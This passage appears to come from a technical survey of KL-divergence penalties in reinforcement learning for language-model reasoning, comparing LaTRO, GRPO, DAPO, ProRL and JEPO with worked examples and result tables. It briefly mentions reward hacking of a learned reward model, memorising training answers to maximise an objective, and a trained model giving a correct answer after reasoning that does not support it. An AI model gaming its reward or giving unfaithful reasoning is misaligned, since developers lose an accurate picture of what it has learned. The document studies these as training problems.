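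*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that leaving out a rationale's own reward makes the baseline independent of that rationale, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that subtracting anything that doesn't depend on the rationale adds no bias. In this simple form, the bias from including a rationale's own reward in the mean would be harmless, because it would multiply every advantage by the same factor, (K − 1)/K, which is two-thirds in the example and 15/16 with LaTRO's K of 16.

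The number of samples matters more for noise. Since the baseline is itself an average of random rewards, it adds 1/(K − 1) of their variance to each advantage, which is 100% with two rationales, 33% with four and 7% with 16. The baseline is still worth using, at least for a related reward. Zhou and colleagues, who reward the probability of the answer instead of its logarithm, found that training a 1.7-billion-parameter model without the leave-one-out baseline lowered its final accuracy by more than 3 points.

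All tokens of a rationale share one advantage. If a rationale contains a mistake but still scores higher than the others sampled for the same question, the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest.

### The two parts of the gradient

For one question, the estimated gradient is

∇J ≈ (1/K) · Σ_k [ A_k · ∇ log π_θ(z_k|x) + ∇ log π_θ(y|x,z_k) ]

As in Tang and colleagues' method, the first part improves the rationales and the second improves how the model uses them. The second part also changes the scorer, since log π_θ(y|x,z) is the main term of the reward, so the same rationale can receive a different reward later in training. Chen and colleagues call the first part self-improvement and the second self-reward.

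Zhou and colleagues object that the second part has a fixed weight of 1, however bad the rationale. In their example, a rationale ends with a total of 7 apples when the right answer is 6. LaTRO still trains the model to write 6 after it, and they suspect this teaches the model to disregard its reasoning. Their method multiplies the second part by the probability of the right answer given the rationale. If the model would write 6 after that rationale 2% of the time, the weight is 0.02.

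The objection has some merit. The fixed weight is correct for J, but training on the log marginal likelihood would weight each rationale by its posterior probability. At the start of training in the toy case, rationale A would then account for 22% of the answer training, compared with 70% under LaTRO. The difference shrinks as the model's rationales approach the posterior, because the model then seldom writes A. The mismatch that Zhou and colleagues describe should therefore be worst early in training. They offer it as a hypothesis and did not test the weighting on its own.

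A related problem is that a model could maximise the objective on the training questions by memorising the answers. J can never exceed zero, and with a positive β it reaches zero only when the model writes rationales exactly as the base model does and gives the right answer with certainty after every one. Once the model had memorised the answers, the rewards would all be equal apart from the penalty, which would pull the rationales back to the base model's. Memorised answers don't help on new questions, so they can't explain better test scores, but the training time spent on them is wasted.

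In one published sample, the trained model gives the right answer after reasoning that does not support it. Asked to order water, ice and steam from coldest to hottest, Llama-3.1-8B trained with LaTRO wrote that ice is typically at about 0°C and that water is also at 0°C, then called ice the coldest and chose the correct option. The base model had chosen the reverse order. Chen and colleagues mark no error in the trained model's text. They also did not pair the trained model's rationales with the base model's answers, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from each part of the gradient. On grade-school arithmetic, most of the improvement probably came from the rationales, because they usually end with the result.

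### Results on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge

Chen and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They set K to 16 and L to 500, with β at 0.05 for GSM8K and 0.25 for ARC-Challenge. They allowed at most six passes over the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, or about 717,000 sampled rationales.

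| Accuracy in % | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 8 | ARC-Challenge, greedy | ARC-Challenge, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, base model | 72.9 | 74.0 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| Phi-3.5, supervised | 75.8 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Phi-3.5, LaTRO | 87.6 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| Mistral-7B, base model | 47.8 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 57.2 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B, LaTRO | 67.3 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 78.9 |
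| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 76.8 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 73.2 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LaTRO | 80.1 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 |

With greedy decoding, LaTRO raised accuracy by an average of 12.5 points on GSM8K and about one point on ARC-Challenge. Mistral-7B gained the most on GSM8K and had assigned the lowest probability to the right answers when it answered without a rationale, while Llama-3.1-8B had assigned them the highest and gained the least.

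On GSM8K, the supervised models scored 9.6 points lower on average than the LaTRO models, even though they trained on human-written solutions that LaTRO never used. Phan and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction with TRICE. Part of LaTRO's advantage may reflect a weak baseline, since the supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B overfitted even after Chen and colleagues adjusted its learning rate, and it scored below the model before fine-tuning. The ARC-Challenge comparison is weak evidence about the training methods because the supervised models answered without reasoning, while the others reasoned first. The dataset has no written solutions, so the supervised models had been trained to answer directly.

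Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for both LaTRO and supervised training, which inflates the trained models' scores but not the base models'. An accuracy near 83% on the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If twelve equally good checkpoints, one for each pass over the training data, had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 1.8 points above its true level. Checkpoints from one run agree on most questions, so the real inflation is smaller. It could still account for much of a one-point gain, but not for the 12.5-point gain on GSM8K.

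Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain on ARC-Challenge was small because the models were already good at these questions. Other possible causes are the training set, which was less than a sixth the size of GSM8K's, and β, which was five times higher.

Voting gives indirect evidence about collapse, because a model that always wrote the same rationale would gain nothing from it. On GSM8K, voting added 2.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B before LaTRO and 6.9 after. The gain rose from 1.1 to 2.9 points for Phi-3.5 and fell from 10.4 to 6.5 for Mistral-7B. So the trained models still produced varied attempts, even with β = 0.05. These results don't show whether the attempts stayed close to the base model's style, and Chen and colleagues report no KL divergences.

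### Rationales of 200 tokens

Chen and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5 on GSM8K with a limit of 200 tokens per rationale and compared it with the base model and the version trained at 500. They tested limits from 200 to 1,000 tokens, and accuracy stopped rising at about 500. A limit of 200 reduced accuracy, but much less for the model trained under that limit, because it had learned to write more concisely. One problem was to find the cost of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that price. The base model ran out of tokens while introducing its next step. The trained model calculated that each pair of glasses costs $8 and multiplied by eight pairs to get $64.

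The KL penalty does little to prevent this kind of change if the base model already writes concise reasoning occasionally. Suppose the base model finishes within 200 tokens 10% of the time. A model that kept only those rationales, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the base model. At β = 0.05, this would lower the reward by 0.12 points, but avoiding truncation penalties would raise it by 1.8 points on average.

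### An instruction-tuned prior

Chen and colleagues conclude that pre-trained language models have latent reasoning abilities that training can unlock, but all three of their base models had already been instruction-tuned and respond to "Let's think step by step" with an orderly solution. The prior in these experiments is therefore a model already trained to be a helpful assistant, and the KL penalty measures distance from that assistant's style. This is a favourable starting point because the rationales the method needs to find are already fairly common under the prior.

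In *In-Token Rationality Optimization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their own method against LaTRO as a baseline. They used five Qwen models that had not been instruction-tuned and trained them on about 9,200 of the harder problems in MATH. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Accuracy in % | Before training | Supervised | LaTRO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
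| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.7 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.6 | 21.7 | 26.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5 | 24.5 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 |

LaTRO again beat supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, but it made four of the five models slightly worse and scored below GRPO every time. GRPO here used a checker on the final answer.

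These results count against LaTRO as a general recipe, but they don't isolate the effect of the prior. Zhu and colleagues sampled four rationales per question instead of 16, which makes the leave-one-out baseline noisier. They also used no prompt template, and their problems were harder than GSM8K's. The strength of the penalty is unclear, because they write LaTRO's objective with a coefficient of 1 but say they ran the baselines with the recommended settings. They may also have tuned LaTRO less carefully than their own method, as researchers usually do with rival methods.

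### No test of β

Chen and colleagues don't explain why they set β so far below the theory's value of 1, or why the two datasets needed different values. Their ablations vary only the length limit and the number of votes. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a run with another β on the same dataset, or without the penalty. The GSM8K results therefore show that training with this reward and a weak penalty can work well, but not whether the penalty contributed.

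Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the nearest test, using the same log-probability reward and leave-one-out baseline on instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters. For questions with long answers, such as proofs, they first trained without a KL term, and the rationales shrank to a handful of tokens. A larger KL coefficient kept the rationales longer, but the right answers became less probable. For those models and that amount of training, the text that the penalty preserved was not helping.

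On mathematics problems with short answers, which are closer to GSM8K, a KL coefficient of only 0.001 was enough for the rationales to recover after shortening at first, and accuracy with greedy decoding rose well above the untrained models'. This coefficient is not strictly comparable with LaTRO's because the KL term was added to the loss instead of the reward. But it is one-fiftieth of the coefficient LaTRO used on GSM8K, which suggests that large accuracy gains from this reward do not require a penalty as strong as LaTRO's.

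## Reinforcement learning with checked answers: the KL penalty kept, reset and dropped

LaTRO rewards a rationale by how probable it makes the known answer. The best-known reasoning models of 2025 learned from a cruder signal, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a rationale and an answer, and a checker gives the response a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Because every correct response gets the same reward, the KL penalty serves a different purpose than it does in LaTRO. Developers disagree about whether to use it at all.

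### Group relative policy optimization

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used GRPO to train two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model without instruction tuning and learned from rewards alone, while DeepSeek-R1 also went through several stages of fine-tuning. R1-Zero's training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 8,192 responses, 16 to each of 512 questions. Each response o contains a rationale and an answer.
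2. Fixed rules reward a correct answer and, with equal weight, the required format.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage A. It subtracts the mean of the 16 rewards for that question and divides by their standard deviation.
4. The program splits the responses into 16 batches and updates the model once on each.

For one response, the objective is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · (r − log r − 1)

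where ρ = π_θ(o|x) / π_old(o|x) compares the current model with the version that wrote the responses, and r = π_ref(o|x) / π_θ(o|x) compares it with the reference model. The last bracket is an estimate of the KL divergence.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, ignoring the format reward. Each right response then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the KL term is the only part of the objective that still affects training on that question, and it pulls the model back toward the reference.

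Clipping limits how much the model can change on one set of samples. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it. R1's first stage of reinforcement learning used ε = 10, which raises that limit to 11 times. Guo and colleagues warn that a low ε removes the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high ε may make training unstable.

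They write both ratios for whole responses. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, writes GRPO's objective token by token, a form common in training code. In both forms, the penalty covers the rationale and the answer, whereas LaTRO's penalty covers only the rationale.

### The optimum under a 0/1 reward

The best distribution under a KL penalty multiplies each text's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β) and renormalises. With a 0/1 reward, that factor is e^(1/β) for every correct text and 1 for every wrong one. Take the base model as the reference and let p be its accuracy on a question. The accuracy μ of the optimum then satisfies

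μ / (1 − μ) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

The odds of a correct response rise by a factor of e^(1/β), but the relative odds of any two correct responses stay the same as in the base model. At a base accuracy of 10%, the odds of a correct response are 1 to 9. Setting β to 0.5 multiplies these odds by 7.4, which raises accuracy to 45%. Setting it to 0.1 multiplies them by 22,026, which raises accuracy to 99.96%.

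*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also derives the KL divergence that the optimum needs to reach accuracy μ:

KL = μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

As the KL coefficient β goes to zero, the optimal policy's accuracy μ goes to 1 and its KL divergence from the base model approaches −log p, where p is the base model's accuracy. Conditioning the base model on correctness therefore gives a divergence of 2.3 nats when p is 10% and 9.2 nats when p is 0.01%.

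| β | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy, from 10% | KL cost, from 10% (nats) | Accuracy, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 1.96 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 69% |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | no limit | 100% | 2.30 | 100% |

A single β thus sets a different target accuracy for every question. Marc Dymetman, who wrote the paper, suggests choosing the target instead and working out β from it. A target of 90% needs a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

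In the toy case with rationales A, B and C, full conditioning gives the odd-looking rationale C 15.6% of the posterior probability. Under LaTRO's log-probability reward, lowering β to 0.05 raised C's share to 95%. The checker rewards a complete response, so A earns as much as C when either is followed by the right answer. The model can keep writing A and learn to finish it correctly. In theory, then, the KL penalty preserves the base model's variety of correct responses even when β is very small, but nothing preserves it when β = 0.

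### DeepSeek's coefficient and its changing reference

Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 for both R1-Zero and R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. At that value, going from 10% accuracy to 100% gains 0.9 in expected reward and costs 0.0023 in penalty, so the penalty hardly affects the accuracy of the optimum. It can still discourage drift that the task doesn't require. A shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 500 nats over a rationale of 10,000 tokens, which costs 0.5. (Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation weakens the penalty further. At 10% accuracy the standard deviation is 0.3, so a correct answer is worth 3.3 more than a wrong one instead of 1.)

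While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Training ran for 10,400 steps and so used 26 references. The penalty measured distance from the base model only during the first 400 steps. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that a model can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its rationales began to mix English and Chinese.

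If each period of training reached its optimum, k periods with resets would give the same result as a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/k, as in the toy case with a moving prior. Real runs stop short of the optimum, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference then worked better than keeping the first reference and lowering β to β/i in the i-th period, which in turn worked better than a constant β. The paper attributes the advantage of resetting to each new reference keeping the model near a region where the reward has proved reliable. That experiment used a reward model fitted to human judgments, which is easier to exploit than a checker for mathematics, so the advantage may be smaller for checked answers.

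### Errors in the KL estimate

On average, the estimate r − log r − 1 correctly measures the KL divergence. For a sample from the trained model, the obvious estimate is −log r, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, and its average is the KL divergence by definition. Adding r − 1 leaves the average unchanged, because r averages to 1 over the trained model's samples. It also ensures that no individual estimate is negative.

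If the reference model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and training changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.105 nats. The plain log-ratio is 0.693 for the first token and −0.288 for the second, while GRPO's estimate is 0.193 and 0.046. Weighted by the trained model's probabilities, both estimates average 0.105, but GRPO's varies much less.

Training uses the gradient of the KL divergence, however, and differentiating a correct estimate of the divergence can give the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers. These projects and papers estimate the divergence on sampled texts and let the software differentiate the estimate. That treats the texts as fixed, but changing the model also changes which texts it samples.

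*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out the consequences for the three common estimators:

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient if differentiated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log r | correct | zero |
| K2 | ½ (log r)² | wrong | correct |
| K3, used in GRPO | r − log r − 1 | correct | that of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) |

Differentiating K1 gives no KL penalty on average and only adds noise. Differentiating K3 does restrain the model, but it penalizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the objective.

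The two directions are close while the models are similar. They differ on tokens whose probability has changed a lot, because K3 multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − r instead of the correct weight, −log r. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trained model gives it 0.9, the correct weight is 6.8 and K3's is 1.0. With the two probabilities swapped, the correct weight is −6.8 and K3's is −899. K3 therefore corrects too weakly when training has made a token much more likely, and far too strongly on the rare occasions when the model samples a token that training has made very unlikely. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with K3, and stable learning only with K2. Its experiments used language models that fill in text over several passes, and applied the estimator to whole sequences,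 whose ratios can be more extreme than those of single tokens.

The error also changes the meaning of β. Maximising the 0/1 reward minus β times the forward KL divergence gives

q(z) = β · π₀(z) / (λ − v(z))

where v is the reward and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Correct responses keep their relative odds here too. But from a base accuracy of 10%, the optimum is 59% at β = 0.5 instead of 45%, and 91% at β = 0.1 instead of 99.96%. Two teams that report the same coefficient may be applying penalties of quite different strength.

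Subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward, as LaTRO does, gives the correct gradient on fresh samples. PPO, from which GRPO derives, handles the penalty in a similar way, token by token. *DeepSeek-R1* argues for moving the penalty into the loss because a penalty in the reward accumulates over the response and may discourage long reasoning. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) takes as its standard the gradient for the whole response, which multiplies each token's gradient by the log-ratio of the entire response, so the update to an early token also reflects the text that follows it. A loss that treats each token separately omits this effect and does not penalize an early phrase for leading to later text that is unlikely under the reference model.

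### DAPO: training without the penalty

*DAPO* dropped the KL term. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas learning to write long rationales does move a model far, so the term is unnecessary.

The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model without instruction tuning, and tested it on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Ignoring the loss on truncated responses raised the score to 36%, loosening the upper limit on clipping raised it to 38%, gradually penalizing excessive length raised it to 41%, and weighting every token equally raised it to 42%. Discarding questions whose sampled responses were all right or all wrong brought it to 50%. DeepSeek's run on the same base model had reached 47% with twice as many steps.

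No step in this series changes only the KL term, so the result shows that a model can reach high accuracy without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. Two of the other changes are also related to the penalty's role. One discards the questions on which a KL term would be the only active part of the objective. The other loosens the clipping limit and is meant to preserve variety. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one set of samples, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 1.28, after which the model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) no longer fell as it had.

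### Prolonged training with a small penalty and resets

Researchers at NVIDIA kept the penalty in ProRL, their work on prolonged reinforcement learning. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe a prolonged run in detail in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using GRPO with DAPO's looser clipping and its filtering of questions. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's.

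They attribute their disagreement with DAPO to the models each started from. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty mostly applies to models that have had no fine-tuning and must change a great deal before they can reason at length. Their own model had already learned to write long, coherent rationales from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its reference model had more worth preserving. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theory, in a simplified setting where the model learns to find paths. The penalty keeps probability on valid alternatives but lowers training accuracy somewhat, so it is worth using if the base model is capable but not if it is weak.

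Liu, Diao and colleagues compared plain GRPO with three variants, which added a KL penalty (β = 0.0001), looser clipping, or an entropy bonus that switched on and off. Under plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. Each variant reduced the drop to some degree. The researchers chose the KL penalty together with looser clipping because the entropy bonus needed careful tuning. The comparison is direct evidence that even a tiny penalty can affect entropy, but it used one small model and doesn't establish how much the penalty adds to looser clipping.

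Their run had eight stages. When the first went on too long, scores on competitive programming problems fell suddenly. In other stages, improvement stopped while the KL divergence spiked. They responded with a hard reset, which makes the current model the new reference and clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and training improved again. They changed no other settings after the first reset, and validation scores continued to rise. Two later resets came in stages that also doubled the number of samples per question from 16 to 32. Because a hard reset changes both the optimizer and the reference, it is uncertain how much the new reference alone contributed.

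They also report that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which is surprising given its coefficient of 0.0001. Their use of the K3 estimate may explain this. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the trained model gives it 0.0001, r is 9,000 and that one token adds about 0.9 to the penalty. The trained model would write such a token only once in 10,000 chances, but a batch of long responses contains millions of tokens.

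### Practice in 2026

Developers now run reinforcement learning for much longer, which makes a fixed reference harder to justify. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1. For Beam, an open model released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many as pre-training. Lambert presents reinforcement learning at this scale mainly as a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. The lecture focuses on systems that generate and train at the same time, mismatches between the software for those two jobs, and corrections for outdated samples, and the KL penalty is not a main topic.

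A related KL term has returned in distillation. According to Lambert, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra share DeepSeek-V4's approach of training a single student to match several specialists on the student's own samples. The loss is usually a reverse KL divergence from the specialist. The reference model has therefore already been through reinforcement learning, and the student is trained to match it rather than just stay close to it.

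*EMA Policy Gradient* replaces occasional resets with a reference that moves continuously as a running average of the trained model. Other papers still test fixed coefficients. *PrAg-PO* (2026) ran GRPO for longer than usual with β = 0.04, the original default in the training library TRL. Compared with a weaker penalty, this delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. At β = 0.04, a drift of 0.05 nats per token over just 1,000 tokens would subtract 2 points from the reward, twice what a correct answer earns.

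### Whether the penalty preserves variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the KL-regularised optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model can generate, and concludes that such training cannot collapse. The guarantee is weak because that probability can be too small for the response ever to appear in practice. If one response's reward is 0.01 lower than another's and β is 0.001, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Equal rewards avoid this problem, which is why the 0/1 case looks favourable in theory.

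Even with equal rewards, the policy gradient favours correct responses that are already common. In a model with a separate adjustable score for every text, each update raises the score of a correct text in proportion to its current probability, because the model samples common texts more often. In the toy case, B followed by the right answer has a probability of 0.20 and C followed by the right answer has 0.05. B's score rises four times as fast, so its lead over C grows although both receive the same reward. A KL penalty counteracts this once the odds have moved away from the reference model's.

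*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. If the gradient step treats the divisor as a constant, it pushes B and C equally, and the model settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, much as a GFlowNet does. A KL penalty can still be added to keep the model near the reference, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

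*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that a weak penalty can itself lead to collapse, because real models cannot match the ideal distribution exactly. One of its examples has five possible outputs, of which three are correct:

| | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Correct 3 | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Ideal | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
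| Varied candidate | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 93% |
| Lopsided candidate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% |

If a model can reach only the two candidates, the choice depends on β. The varied one is 0.44 nats from the base model and the lopsided one 1.22. The lopsided candidate is 0.05 more accurate but 0.78 nats further away, so it has the higher objective whenever β is below about 0.064. At DeepSeek's 0.001, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy offsets one nat of divergence. Dymetman expects small coefficients to favour writing one memorised solution, because this is easy for a language model compared with spreading probability over all correct solutions in the right proportions. This prediction is qualitative, as the paper acknowledges, and its strength depends on how closely a large model can approximate the ideal.

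Raising β does not fully solve the problem either. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL divergence while varying the coefficient. A stronger penalty reduced reverse KL drastically but forward KL much more slowly. Forward KL is large when a model has stopped producing things the reference would write, so the trained models still wrote text that was likely under the reference but lost some of the reference's ways of reasoning. K3's average gradient is that of forward KL, which should help, but it corrects for a lost way of reasoning only when the model samples it, which almost never happens.

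The KL divergence from the base model can be split into three parts, which measure the change in the total probability of a correct response, the change in relative probabilities among correct responses, and the change in relative probabilities among wrong ones. Only the second matters for preserving a variety of good solutions, but the usual penalty applies to all three. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that separates the total probability of being correct from its distribution among correct responses. In theory, this removes the loss of accuracy that an ordinary penalty causes when the reference model is imperfect.

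### Staying close without a penalty

Even without a penalty, training on a model's own samples tends to leave it close to where it started, a finding that Shenfeld and colleagues named RL's Razor. The same preference for common responses helps to explain it. A model that always wrote B followed by the right answer would be 1.61 nats from the base model, and one that always wrote C followed by the right answer would be 3.00 nats away. The closest distribution with perfect accuracy is 1.14 nats away. The policy gradient favours B, so even a complete collapse would probably end at B, the nearer of the two. Fine-tuning on text from elsewhere has no such tendency. If the base model would write a given human solution with probability e^−100, a model that learned to reproduce it exactly would move 100 nats.

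The process that narrows a model's range of solutions can also keep the model close to its starting point, so a low KL divergence from the base model is not evidence that its solutions are varied.

Staying close to the base model also does not protect what the model learns during training, because a fixed reference can only protect abilities that it already has. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies problems that a model learns to solve during reinforcement learning and later loses again. It compares ordinary training, KL penalties with β at 0.001 and 0.01, and replay, which trains again on the model's earlier successes. On mathematics, both penalties limited the gains and still left more lasting losses than replay did. On programming, where the base model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that ability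 but sharply limited further improvement.

### Sharpening or new abilities

If the optimum only reweights what the base model could already write, perhaps the model learns nothing new from reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the measure also counts problems that the model solves only rarely.

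They compared Llama and Qwen models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The two strongest trained models, one of them DAPO's, were almost 30 points ahead on AIME with one attempt but still fell behind with many. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

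Some late successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the rationales for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound rationale for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one ambiguous case for the base model. They found that the trained models' rationales were already fairly probable under the base models. They conclude that current training makes a model find known solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. Distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

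Two invented problems illustrate how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%, because the trained model will probably not solve the second problem in 128 attempts.

For any single question, the KL-regularised optimum is more accurate than the base model at every β, so pass@k should rise at every k. The observed fall in pass@k must have another cause, such as updates on one question that damage performance on another, or too few samples on hard questions. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all 16 responses fail, and its averaging also favours easier questions. The narrowing is thus a fault of the training in these experiments, and better training may avoid it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement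 Learning* supports this reading, since its models, trained without any KL penalty, beat their base models in most comparisons when given many attempts.

The ProRL researchers disagree and argue that long enough training adds abilities. The results in *Scaling Up RL* are consistent with that, but they are weaker evidence than pass@k at large k. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 13.9 on programming, and the score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8. Yue and colleagues also find gains at k = 1, so these gains could come from either new abilities or sharpening. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of tags even on easy arithmetic. On some harder types of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues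 against Yue and colleagues' conclusion, for training that controls the order of the questions.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as new. A language model gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking nothing it writes is new. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limit the test to realistic numbers of attempts. But a solution that the base model finds once in a million attempts would almost never appear in 1,024, and a KL penalty would not prevent training from making it common. At β = 0.05, the optimum would raise that success rate to 99.8%.

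Finding such a solution is the harder problem. R1-Zero went through its training questions about 1.6 times with 16 samples each, or roughly 26 attempts per question, so it had practically no chance of sampling a one-in-a-million solution directly. If it learned to solve such questions, it did so by applying methods learned on easier ones. Neither the formula for the optimum nor the base model's pass@k on the hard questions can predict how far those methods transfer.

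## Training without a checker: rewarding the probability of a reference answer

No program can reliably mark a written proof, a legal argument or a free-form explanation, so the training recipe behind DeepSeek-R1 does not cover them. But datasets often contain one good answer to such a question, called a reference answer, which is all the latent-variable view requires. The reward for a rationale depends on how probable it makes that answer, as in LaTRO. Later methods differ mainly in whether they reward the probability itself, its logarithm or an average over tokens.

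### JEPO: a bound without a second model

Tang and colleagues call their method JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization). Its single-sample version maximises the simple bound, the average log-probability of the reference answer over the model's own rationales. The gradient has one part for the rationales and one for the answer, and is the same as LaTRO's without the KL penalty.

The multi-sample version averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Let m be the mean probability of the reference answer over all n rationales, and m_(−i) the mean without rationale i. The gradient estimate is

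Σ_i (log m − log m_(−i)) · ∇ log π_θ(z_i|x) + ∇ log m

Suppose the model samples rationales A and B from the toy case, and the right answer has probability 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. Then m is 0.45, and the multi-sample version gives A a weight of −0.58 and B a weight of +1.50. The single-sample version, which divides the update by the number of rationales, gives −1.04 and +1.04, so the multi-sample version penalizes the bad rationale less.

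The answer part of the gradient also changes, because the gradient of log m weights each rationale by its share of the total probability, which is 11% for A and 89% for B, whereas the single-sample version gives each 50%. Zhou and colleagues object that JEPO and LaTRO train the model to give the right answer even after bad reasoning. But they compare their own gradient with the single-sample one, and the multi-sample version largely avoids this problem.

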